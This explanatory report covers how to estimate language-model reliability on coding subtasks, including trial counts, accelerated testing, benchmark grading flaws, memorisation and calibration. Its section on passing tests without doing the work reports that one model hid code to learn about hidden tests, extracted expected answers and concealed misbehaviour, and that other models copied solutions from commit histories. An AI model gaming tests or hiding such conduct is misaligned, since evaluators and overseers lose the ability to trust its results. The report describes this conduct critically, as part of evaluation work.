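Suppose the theatre's migration involves rewriting 20 functions. Seventeen are inside a domain where the model gets each one right 98% of the time. The other three claim seats, and the model gets each of those right only 60% of the time. If the outcomes are independent and nobody checks the work, the model has about a 15% chance of getting all 20 right. If a programmer who is right 99% of the time writes the three difficult functions instead, the chance that all 20 are right rises to 69%. Those three functions account for about four-fifths of the expected errors when the model writes everything.

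The gain depends on separating the three functions cleanly. If the seat-claiming code needs a new column that every other function must handle, the programmer's work will change the other 17 subtasks. In that case, the programmer should write the seat-claiming code first, and the team should assign the rest once the column is settled.

### Conditions that are measurable but uninformative

Rain belongs in a vehicle's domain because it affects what the sensors can detect and how the vehicle handles. The case for including most conditions in the sample domain is weaker. Repository size is easy to measure, but a model that rewrites one small function may never open most of the repository. Even the time a task takes people, which predicts failure well across METR's whole suite, hardly predicted scores on document tasks in *Beyond pass@1*.

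The earlier retry example, in which four-fifths of the subtasks are easy (95% success) and one-fifth are hard (20% success), also shows what an entry rule has to do.

| Entry rule | Share of subtasks admitted | Success rate of admitted subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% |
| Excludes a quarter of both kinds | 75% | 80% |
| Excludes half of the hard and a tenth of the easy | 82% | 86% |
| Excludes nine-tenths of the hard and a tenth of the easy | 74% | 93% |

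The rule that excludes a quarter of both kinds makes the domain look stricter, but it sends a quarter of the work to people without improving reliability. ISO's demand for objective boundaries may encourage this mistake, because lines and files are easier to count than the difficulty of a concurrency problem. A team can check for it by running some subtasks from just outside each limit. If they succeed as often as those inside, the limit is probably not helping.

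### Conditions that show up too late

Other conditions predict failure well but become visible only after the work has started, so they can be exit conditions but not part of an entry check. One is the number of places that actually need changing. Another is a failed edit, after which SWE-agent was much less likely to succeed. The harness could stop a session after two failed edits to the same function, restore the code and reconsider the subtask. This discards the session's work, but there is little to discard if the subtask is short.

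A trial investigation can reveal some of these conditions earlier. Before anyone edits the write path, a read-only session could list every function that claims or releases a seat. If the list has nine functions in six files, the team knows that the subtask won't fit a limit of three files. But the investigation can miss a function, so the harness would still have to count files during the work.

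If the code rests on a misunderstanding of the problem, the evidence, such as a double booking, may appear only weeks after release. Neither an entry check nor a monitor on the coding session will reveal the misunderstanding. For work like this, it is safer to treat unknown conditions as outside the model's reliable domain until the team has a test that can expose the failure.

### Reliability for a particular user

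Even a well-chosen domain leaves open how often a given team will see failures. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that reliability belongs to a model together with a specified group of users and their conditions of use. The argument comes from conventional software engineering. In the simplest case, a program either fails or doesn't on each possible task x. If F(x) is 1 when it fails and 0 when it doesn't, and P(x) is how often the task comes up, the chance that it fails on the next task is

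Σ P(x) × F(x)

Two users of the same program can have different failure rates even when they agree on F, because P differs between them. They may also disagree on F, for example if one counts a correct but slow query as a failure and the other doesn't.

Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. The number of faults in a program is therefore a poor measure of its reliability.

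Benchmark scores have a similar limitation. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user could expect about 87% if nine-tenths of their work resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, and about 59% if the proportions were reversed. In a study that Zhao cites, reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning also altered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. That model is old and small, so the effect may be much weaker in current ones. Still, two programmers who describe the same subtask differently may get different reliability, and trials that use only one programmer's wording won't reveal the difference.

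Zhao proposes replacing general scores with versioned claims. In the example, a company would accept a version of a customer-support system for billing disputes only if it could be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice. The claim specifies the customers, what counts as one conversation, how reviewers judge failures and when the claim expires. In the invented test results, 1.8% of conversations fail, but the upper confidence limit is 2.9%, so the company doesn't accept the system. The true rate may well be below 2.5%, but the evidence isn't strong enough to show it.

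If the conversations were independent, those figures would correspond to about 670 conversations. At the same failure rate, the company would need about 1,400 to bring the upper limit below 2.5%. The theatre's migration has only 20 functions, so its team would have to combine results from other jobs and justify treating them as similar, or accept that it can't support such a precise claim. Zhao considers "unsupported" a proper assessment result, and better than a forced estimate.

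A claim also has to include the versions of the model, the profile and the verifier, because each can change separately. If the theatre's team adds old bookings without prices to its recorded requests, the measured failure rate may rise even though the model is the same. A new repository raises the same issue as a new city does for a self-driving car. Under a 2026 proposal for UN guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, a car's domain might not need to change if the new area falls within its existing limits. But if traffic laws or driving behaviour there differ from those the makers have shown the system can comply with, they would have to amend its safety case, the documented argument that it is safe. For a coding team, another service with the same language and kinds of tests might stay inside the domain, but one that represents missing prices differently would need new trials.

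Zhao's scheme has not been validated as a whole, and it covers services that answer users, not agents that edit files and run commands. Zhao suggests that for an agent, the unit to assess may be a complete run, including its tools, permissions and any help from people. Assessors would also have to look for harmful side effects, since an agent can return a correct function after deleting something it shouldn't have touched. The full statistical programme is probably too much for most software teams, but they can easily record the model, instructions, tests and kind of subtask beside each result. They can then see which results still apply when one of these conditions changes.

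## Testing under harder conditions to estimate reliability sooner

A team that records every trial with its versions and conditions may still have too few trials to support the reliability claim it needs to make. The more reliable a model is, the longer the team has to wait to see it fail. Hardware engineers have the same problem with parts that should last for decades, so they test them under harsher conditions than normal use and calculate from the results how long the parts would last normally. Statisticians have proposed doing the same with AI systems, but the calculation needs a law that relates stress to failure, and no such law has been established for language models.

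### How many trials a claim takes

Suppose that trials are independent and each succeeds with probability R. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is R^n. To claim with 95% confidence that a model's reliability is at least R, a team needs a run of successes so long that a model exactly at R would produce it no more than 5% of the time:

R^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R)

For R = 99%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the team needs 299 trials without a failure. When failures are rare, the formula gives about 3 divided by the failure rate.

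| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A model can be as reliable as claimed and still fail the test. A model with a true reliability of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, and one with a true reliability of 99.9% has a 74% chance.

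For the theatre's 20 functions to all be right 90% of the time without checks, each must be about 99.5% reliable. Showing that level of reliability takes 569 trials without a failure. Because repeated runs of the same task tend to agree, these trials have to cover many different functions.

### Limits for critical software

Test times are far longer for aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system that can have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would need about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would need 114 years.

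Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from how it has fallen as programmers removed bugs. In one experiment, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

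Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by a different calculation in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If we know nothing in advance about a system's failure rate and then see it run for some period without failure, it has only about a 50% chance of running for as long again without failure. For example, after 299 successful trials, the chance that the next 300 all succeed is about 50%. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later called the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

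A coding subtask needs much less reliability than a flight control system and runs much less often. Butler and Finelli show how much the rate of use matters, assuming that testing one input takes a tenth of a second. Testing to their reliability target would take 1.14 million years if the system receives ten inputs a second in normal use, but 16 days if it receives one a month. The theatre has 20 functions to rewrite, so its rate of use is near the low end of that range. However, one trial may take a model several minutes, and someone also has to check whether the result is right.

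### How hardware engineers speed up a test

According to *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006), makers of a communications satellite may have eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years. The simplest way to speed up a test is to use the product more often. A washing machine bearing might last 12 years at eight loads a week, but only about ten months at 16 loads a day.

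Engineers can also raise a stress variable, such as temperature, humidity or voltage, so that the part deteriorates faster. For temperature they often use the Arrhenius law, which gives the rate of a simple chemical reaction:

rate = γ × exp(−E / (k × T))

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and γ and E depend on the material. E, the activation energy, sets how strongly the reaction responds to heat. Dividing the rate at the test temperature by the rate at the normal temperature gives the acceleration factor, the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing represents:

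acceleration factor = exp((E/k) × (1/T_normal − 1/T_test))

Escobar and Meeker apply this to a glued electrical component that normally runs at 50 °C. If engineers test it at 120 °C and believe E is between 0.4 and 0.6 electronvolts, the factor is between 12.9 and 46.4. A component that fails after 1,000 hours in the test would last about 18 months to five years in normal use.

The calculation assumes that heat speeds up the same failure that would happen in normal use, without adding a new one. In a test of light-emitting diodes, a new kind of failure appeared at the highest temperature and current. When engineers included those results, they got physically impossible estimates of how long the diodes would last in normal use. Even without a new kind of failure, if two reactions that respond differently to heat both damage a part, their combined rate doesn't follow the Arrhenius law, and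 the reaction that dominates at 120 °C may be unimportant at 50 °C.

Test data contain little information about conditions close to normal use, so they seldom reveal such problems. Escobar and Meeker therefore recommend extrapolating as little as possible. They also quote the engineer R. A. Evans's view that acceleration factors of ten are not unreasonable but that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination".

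Engineers also run harsh tests just to find weaknesses, not to predict how long a product will last. They study each failure and decide whether it could happen in normal use. This judgement can be wrong too. In one case, engineers made a costly effort to remove a fault that normal use would never have caused.

### Counterparts for AI systems

*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) proposes several ways to accelerate tests of AI systems. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) extends them to agents. The last column of this table adds possible versions for the theatre's read path.

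| Form of acceleration | Example from the two papers | Version for the read path |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent use | Driving a test car 200 miles a day instead of 20 | Running trials on many functions in parallel overnight |
| Harder or noisier inputs | Showing identical twins to a face recogniser | Old bookings in odd formats, or vague instructions |
| Injected faults | Crashes, omissions and wrong values | A test query that times out or returns half the rows |
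| Conditions outside the training data | Objects that the system has never seen | A little-known database library |

More frequent use is the safest of these because it leaves each trial unchanged. But it saves only calendar time, since the team still needs 299 successes to show 99% reliability. It can also change the conditions by accident. A toaster has to cool between cycles for the test to reproduce the failures it would have in a kitchen, and a hundred sessions that share one overloaded test database may run into timeouts that a single session would not.

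The other forms make failures more frequent in each trial, so the team needs an acceleration factor to convert the measured failure rate to the rate under normal conditions. Hong and colleagues call modelling this factor the key step. They doubt that ageing has a counterpart in software testing, since software usually doesn't age. A coding session comes closer to ageing than most software does, because old output and mistakes build up in its context, so context length is a natural stress variable to try.

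Researchers have already tested models and agents under several of these stresses. Pan and colleagues describe a laboratory test in which experimenters altered images by set amounts to mislead a classifier, then tracked its errors as they retrained it. They also cite *AgentChaos*, which injected faults into the web traffic of agent systems and found that reliability depended on the surrounding software as well as the model. Sinha and colleagues' planted errors and Serval's irrelevant text are other examples. These experiments can show what makes a system fail, but not how often it fails in normal use. Pan and colleagues conclude that studies of agents with simulated tasks or constructed faults can't be used to estimate failure rates until observations from actual use confirm the mechanisms.

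### Extrapolating from long contexts

Suppose the theatre's team wants to know how often read-path subtasks fail in sessions with 20,000 tokens of context. Failures at that length are too rare to count easily, so the team fills the context with old command output and runs 400 trials at each of three longer lengths. Suppose also that subtasks fail only because the model loses a detail, such as the unit of a price, and that this becomes twice as likely with every 20,000 tokens added. The team sees 4 failures at 80,000 tokens, 16 at 120,000 and 64 at 160,000. The failure rate at 80,000 tokens is therefore 1%, and halving it three times gives 0.125% at 20,000 tokens.

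Even in this ideal case, testing under harder conditions is less efficient than it looks. The team has to use 84 failures to estimate how quickly failures double, and a small error in that estimate grows when the team extrapolates to 20,000 tokens. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate there runs from about 0.04% to 0.45%. If the team had run all 1,200 trials at 20,000 tokens and seen one failure, the upper limit would have been almost the same, 0.46%. If the team already knew that failures double every 20,000 tokens, it could use the 84 failures to estimate the rate to within about 25%.

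Suppose the model also misreads the requirements in 0.5% of trials, regardless of context length. The table shows the expected number of failures in 400 trials and the number predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the three longest contexts.

| Context length | Lost details | Misread requirements | All failures | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 tokens | 64 | 2 | 66 | 65.5 |
| 120,000 tokens | 16 | 2 | 18 | 19.0 |
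| 80,000 tokens | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 20,000 tokens (normal use) | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The curve comes within one failure of every count in the test, so the team has no reason to doubt it. It predicts a failure rate of 0.21% in normal use, but the true rate is 0.625%, almost three times as high. The team would expect all 20 functions to be right 96% of the time, but the true figure is 88%. Long contexts make lost details much more common but don't affect how often misreadings occur, so the test mostly measures a kind of failure that hardly matters in normal use.

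A failure that occurs only under stress can also make the estimated failure rate too low. Suppose the model never misreads the requirements, but the harness compacts the conversation at about 150,000 tokens, which causes 32 extra failures at the greatest length. These failures make the fitted curve steeper, so extrapolating it back to 20,000 tokens gives an estimate of about 0.06%, half the true rate of 0.125%.

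The team can reduce both errors by reading every failure and sorting them by cause. It could leave out failures caused by compaction, as the engineers did with the diodes' new failure. Misreadings would appear at about the same rate at every length, so the team could estimate that rate separately and add it to the extrapolated rate for lost details. This works only if the team can tell the causes apart and each one turns up in the test. A real model would probably need several such curves, since different kinds of error grew at different rates in Serval's ledger.

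### Testing the likely failures more often

Importance sampling doesn't need a law of stress. The tester picks difficult cases more often than they occur in use, then gives each failure less weight to make up for it. If task x occurs with probability P(x) in use and Q(x) in the test, the estimated failure rate from n trials is

(1/n) × Σ F(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

The sum runs over the trials, and F(x) is again 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. On average, the estimate equals the failure rate in normal use, as long as Q gives every task that can fail some chance of being picked.

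Suppose one function in 100 in a company's projects claims a seat or some other limited resource. The model fails on 30% of those functions and on 0.01% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is 0.31%. In 400 trials with the normal mix, the company would see only about one failure. If half of the trials use functions that claim a resource, about 60 of those 200 fail. To correct for the changed mix, the company counts each of these failures as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, of a failure, which gives about 1.2 failures in 400 trials, or 0.3%. The company would need about 12 times as many trials to get the same precision from the normal mix.

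The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Each ordinary function now has a weight of 1.98, so one unexpected failure there would add half a percentage point to the estimated failure rate, more than doubling it. Even if none of the 200 ordinary functions fails, the company can't rule out a failure rate of 1.5% on them. Importance sampling is therefore better for measuring a known weakness than for showing that there are no others.

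Importance sampling has worked well in simulations of automated vehicles. Ding Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2017) used it to estimate how often a vehicle would crash when another driver cut in ahead of it. They took the distribution of lane changes from recorded driving, simulated the dangerous ones more often and reweighted the results. They estimated that 1,000 simulated miles contained as many challenging events as 2 to 20 million miles on the road. However, the accuracy of the results depends on the simulator. In a study that Hong and colleagues cite, 62.5% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on a test track.

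A few numbers, such as the gap and the difference in speed, can describe a cut-in, and recorded driving shows how often each combination occurs. Programming tasks have no comparable description. A team can count kinds of function, as in the example, but tasks within one kind may differ greatly in difficulty. No published study seems to use importance sampling to estimate a model's reliability on coding subtasks.

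### Forecasting from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small number of queries to a much larger one without making the test conditions harder. Because a model's answers vary, each query has its own probability of producing a given bad behaviour. The researchers estimate this probability for every query in a test and look at the highest values.

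Their forecast comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a sample. Under common conditions, the largest values follow one of a few standard patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues found that if p is the probability for the worst query in a sample, −ln(p) falls roughly as a power of the number of queries. Suppose, for example, that −ln(p) is 12 for the worst of 100 queries and 9 for the worst of 1,000. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, it should be about 5.1 for the worst of 100,000. These three values correspond to probabilities of about 6 in a million, 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 160.

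The researchers tested such forecasts on behaviours including power-seeking and helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. The forecasts were useful for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had tested. Because the test queries come from the same source as the later ones, this method avoids the risk that harder test conditions will introduce a new kind of failure.

This method is harder to apply to code. If the bad behaviour is one specific text, a tester can calculate its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. But a function can be wrong in too many ways to list, so a team would have to estimate its failure probability by running the subtask many times. Measuring a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of runs. The method also forecasts the worst case, whereas a team that divides a job usually needs the average failure rate.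 It too seems to have no published trial on the reliability of coding subtasks.

### Using a check to reduce the number of trials

A team that can't run 569 trials may do better by checking the result at each split point, because the model can then be less reliable. With the verifier from the retry example, which accepts 10% of wrong results, 95% reliability is enough for all 20 accepted functions to be right about 90% of the time. Showing 95% reliability takes 59 trials without a failure.

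The team also has to show that the verifier is good enough. If the team plants 29 different mistakes and the verifier catches them all, the team can be 95% confident that the false acceptance rate is below 10%. Together, the two tests take 88 trials, less than a sixth of the number needed without a check, though the confidence that both claims hold is slightly lower, at about 90%. The planted mistakes have to resemble those the model makes, and trials under stress can supply them. For example, if a long context makes the model confuse pence with pounds, the team can plant that error in a correct function and see whether its tests catch it.

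## Why reliability estimates for learned components fail

A language model is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A team can estimate its reliability only from trials, and the usual calculations assume that the trials resemble the real work, are independent and are graded correctly. If any of these assumptions is false, more trials make the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate.

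### Test tasks that differ from the work

An average score weights each kind of task by its share of the test, which may be far from its share of the real work. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, tested four models on two sets of programming problems and two sets of reading questions. They weighted the scores by the size of each set, so programming made up 15% of the total. With those weights, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds on about 81% of tasks, but a user who asks only for programs would see a success rate of about 48%.

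The researchers chose these weights to demonstrate a method and warn against using them in practice. The prompts or the grading may also have made the programming scores too low, since all four models scored between 44% and 47% on basic Python problems despite differing greatly in ability.

A team can make the same mistake with its own trials. Xingyu Zhao distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often failures will occur. The second kind should resemble normal work. If the theatre's team tests the model on awkward functions collected to find its weaknesses, the failure rate will probably be higher than in normal work. If it tests only functions with plenty of recorded requests, the rate will probably be lower.

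### Trials that repeat one another

Suppose the team has a model rewrite 50 functions six times each, and 285 of the 300 attempts succeed. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the model's reliability would run from about 92% to 97%. But attempts at the same function tend to agree. If the trials come in groups of m and two trials in a group have a correlation of ρ, then n trials carry about as much information as

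n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts are worth about 86, and the interval widens to between 88% and 98%.

Different tasks can also resemble one another. METR's roughly 230 tasks come from about 80 families, some with as many as 20 similar tasks. METR therefore gives each task in a large family less weight. It calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly and randomly sampling families, then tasks within them, then attempts. Each model makes well over a thousand attempts, yet the choice of tasks often leaves its 50% time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions.

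### Averages that hide a weak kind of subtask

A model that succeeds on 95% of subtasks overall may have a 99% success rate on nine-tenths of them and only 59% on the rest. If a team gives it five subtasks of the weaker kind and uses the overall rate to estimate reliability, they will expect all five to succeed 77% of the time, but the actual figure is about 7%.

Dividing a job can cause this error by changing the mix of work that reaches the model. If the theatre's programmers convert the routine functions with a script and leave the seat-claiming functions to the model, the model's average reliability on whole migrations no longer applies.

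Sorting failures by kind helps find a weak group. In 100 trials with the original mix, the model would fail about five times, about four of them on the ten weak subtasks. However, ten trials are too few to measure the success rate on those subtasks well. If six succeed, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 26% to 88%.

### Tests that give the wrong grade

False acceptances and false rejections also distort a team's measured success rate. Both errors are common in published coding tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects, and a model solves one if its code change passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws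 in 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details of one particular implementation. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

Because the reviewers looked at problems that a strong model often failed, 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of all 500. A model that couldn't pass any of them would score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

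OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of those broken, and engineers judged 249 broken in a separate review.

Some of these tests were too lenient, so an incomplete fix could pass. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. Only 531 tasks were sound by the first review and 482 by the second, so at least 56 passes came from broken tasks by the first review and at least 105 by the second. Lenient tests may explain some of these passes. The model may also have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original solution.

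A team that knows its tests' false acceptance rate a and false rejection rate b can find the model's true reliability R by rearranging the earlier formula for the share of attempts that a verifier accepts:

R = (measured success rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

If a grader accepts 10% of wrong results and rejects 5% of correct ones, a measured rate of 78% means a true reliability of 80%. If it actually accepts 30% of wrong results, the same measurement means 74%. The team therefore needs to audit some accepted results as well as the rejected ones. If the grader is a model, people have to check a sample of its grades. Adding a second model isn't enough because, as Xingyu Zhao notes, agreement between graders can't reveal a bias they share.

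### Problems the model has already seen

If a test problem and its solution were in the training data, a model may remember the answer instead of working it out. Its score will then overestimate its reliability on new problems. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the web framework involved, had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

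OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes. When given only one problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced much of the problem's description and fix, including line numbers.

Thirty-one problems are 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. Memory could therefore have a large effect on a benchmark score compared with the differences people use to rank models. It didn't necessarily cause that rise, because the models' coding ability may also have improved. Memory won't help the model with the theatre's private code, so a score from well-known public projects may overstate how well the model will do there.

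### Passing the test without doing the work

An agent with access to files and commands may pass a test without completing the task. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

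The estimate of its 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Scoring the attempts as failures may underestimate what the model could have done honestly. Excluding them assumes the remaining attempts are representative and leaves several of the most informative long tasks without data. Scoring them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR doesn't consider any of the three results robust.

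For a team that needs a working function, cheating is a failure even if the model could have written the function without cheating. To estimate reliability from trials, the team still has to detect the cheating and assume that it will be about as common in real work. That assumption may be wrong, because METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

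Models can also cheat by looking up the answer. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. If the theatre's team uses old changes to its own code as test tasks, it should remove the later history from the copy the model receives.

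### Mistakes in the analysis

Even correctly graded results can give a wrong estimate if the calculation is wrong. Until 3 March 2026, METR's program for fitting its curves included a term that penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the model's estimated horizon was too long. When METR removed the term, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

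Analysts can also reasonably choose different curves. For recent models, METR found that the alternatives it tried could shorten the 50% horizon by up to 35% or double the 80% horizon. Counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on very short tasks as successes almost doubled the model's 80% horizon but cut its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

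The lengths of long tasks are also uncertain. In January 2026 the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. When estimates are noisy, the largest ones are more likely to be too high than too low. METR's rough correction for this would shorten the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but the true effect could be anywhere from zero to 60%. METR has since extended the suite, so these figures apply to the earlier results. One of the original study's main authors has also written, in a post for METR, that many people overstate how precise the horizons are.

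### Models and harnesses that change

A reliability estimate applies to the model, instructions and tools the team tested. Xingyu Zhao cites an earlier study which found that versions of ChatGPT only months apart behaved substantially differently. The surrounding program can affect reliability just as much, as the irrelevant text in Serval's ledger experiment showed.

A change can cause a failure without breaking any single part. In an example from Pan and colleagues, an AI assistant retrieves an outdated maintenance procedure, the model presents it as current and a technician follows it. Similarly, if the theatre's standing instructions contain an old description of the database tables, the model might write correct code for tables that no longer exist.

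### The model's own confidence

A team could avoid many trials if the model could estimate how likely its own result is to be right. These estimates are well calibrated if they match the success rate, so that 90% of results given 90% confidence are right. A team could check this by, for example, collecting a confidence figure with each of 200 results and then grading the results with a reliable test.

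| Stated confidence | Results | Right | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| 80% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 50% | 10 | 4 | 40% |

The model is overconfident at every level. Its average stated confidence is about 90%, but only 81.5% of the results are right. The figures are still useful because results with lower confidence are wrong more often. The team could treat "95%" as 90% and send the other 50 results to a reviewer. But the reviewer would see only 22 of the 37 wrong results, because the model rated the other 15 at 95%.

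A model's reliability estimates can be well calibrated and still not help anyone choose which results to check. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every result an 80% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show which results are more likely to be wrong. An estimate made before the work starts would be the most useful for deciding where to split a task, but at that point the model may not have found all the code it needs to change.

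Xingyu Zhao describes a study of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM model families in which models trained to follow instructions were right more often, but also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible. People missed some of those errors. These models are older than today's, but METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour. A model's confidence figure is of very little use if the model is hiding how it passed a test.

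A team therefore has to measure calibration on its own kinds of subtask, using tests the model can't see, and measure it again when the model changes. Even an unreliable estimate can be somewhat useful as a reason to stop. Pan and colleagues count a system as behaving reliably when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the question to a person.

### Bounds instead of single values

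When a team doesn't know its mix of work or its model's reliability exactly, it can calculate with ranges. Suppose the model gets 97% to 99% of routine functions right and 50% to 70% of seat-claiming ones, and seat-claiming functions make up 10% to 20% of the work. Its overall reliability is then between 88% and 96%, and the chance that 20 functions drawn from this mix are all right is between 7% and 45%. A team using a single estimate of 92% would not see that this range is too wide to support a plan without checks.

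Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues developed a more formal version of this idea. It starts with the number of successes C in N trials for each kind of task. Related kinds share an expected reliability μ and a strength ν, which works like a number of extra trials with that average. For given values of μ and ν, the estimate for one kind of task is

(C + μν) / (N + ν)

The assessor gives ranges for the prior beliefs about μ and ν instead of choosing one set. The method uses the test results to update each set of beliefs it tries within those ranges, combines the kinds of task according to the operational profile, and reports the lowest and highest results. This approach, called imprecise probability, shows how much an estimate depends on beliefs that the trials haven't settled.

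Sharing information between kinds of task can hide a kind on which the model is unreliable. For the ten trials with six successes, the formula gives 75% to 89% if μ is between 90% and 98% and ν is between 10 and 30, but the model's true reliability on these subtasks is 59%. The full method also infers μ and ν from the results, so clear differences between kinds would reduce this effect, but a few kinds with a few trials each may not provide enough evidence of those differences.

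The researchers tested their method on simulated data with a true reliability of 58.6%. With 1,900 trials and the correct operational profile, the widest 90% interval ran from 54.5% to 61.0%. It contained the true value and was about 14% wider than the interval from a simple Bayesian calculation. For 19,000 trials, the paper reports medians of 57.8% to 58.0% and a 90% interval of 58.3% to 60.2%. If these come from the same distributions, at least one must be wrong, because a median can't lie below the lower end of a 90% interval.

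Bounds account for uncertainty about the mix of tasks and about prior beliefs, but they don't correct wrong grades or include kinds of task that nobody listed. The method also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session and that outcomes are independent once the success rates are known. It doesn't cover agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools. Separate subtasks in fresh sessions come closer to meeting these assumptions than one long session does, but a mistake in a shared file can still make several subtasks fail.

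### Repeated runs and new measurements

If the team runs each subtask several times, it can use the correlation between runs to widen its confidence interval. Repeated runs also help find bad tests, since a subtask that a strong model repeatedly fails may have a faulty grader. OpenAI chose the 138 problems for its audit this way. However, a lenient test or a memorized solution makes a model pass consistently, so the team should also inspect some subtasks that always pass.

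Monitoring in use can reveal a change that the trials couldn't have predicted. Suppose a company has a model with a 5% failure rate and investigates whenever at least four subtasks in a batch of 20 fail. About one batch in 63 would cause a false alarm. If an update raised the failure rate to 15%, the company would notice after about 57 subtasks on average, by which time eight or nine would have failed. The theatre's 20 functions would be finished long before that, so a small team has to pool results from several jobs. Monitoring also works only when failures are visible. It would miss double bookings that appear weeks later, and it provides no data on subtasks that the team never gives to the model.

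Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retesting the parts it affects. A stored set of subtasks makes retesting easier because the team can run the old and new versions on the same work. But if the team adjusts its instructions until those subtasks pass, the success rate on them will rise more than the success rate on new work. The team should keep some subtasks out of this tuning and replace them with recent ones as the code changes.

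## Choosing the split points of one software task

Suppose the theatre's team has run enough trials to estimate roughly how often the model gets each part of its migration right: 97% for the schema mapping, 92% for the read path, 60% for the write path and 85% for the backfill. These figures are invented, but differences between kinds of work can be even larger in practice. *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which models moved 1,006 files of database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. The models produced new code for about 85% of the tables but for none of the queries, perhaps because they had to write a specification first, which suits queries badly.

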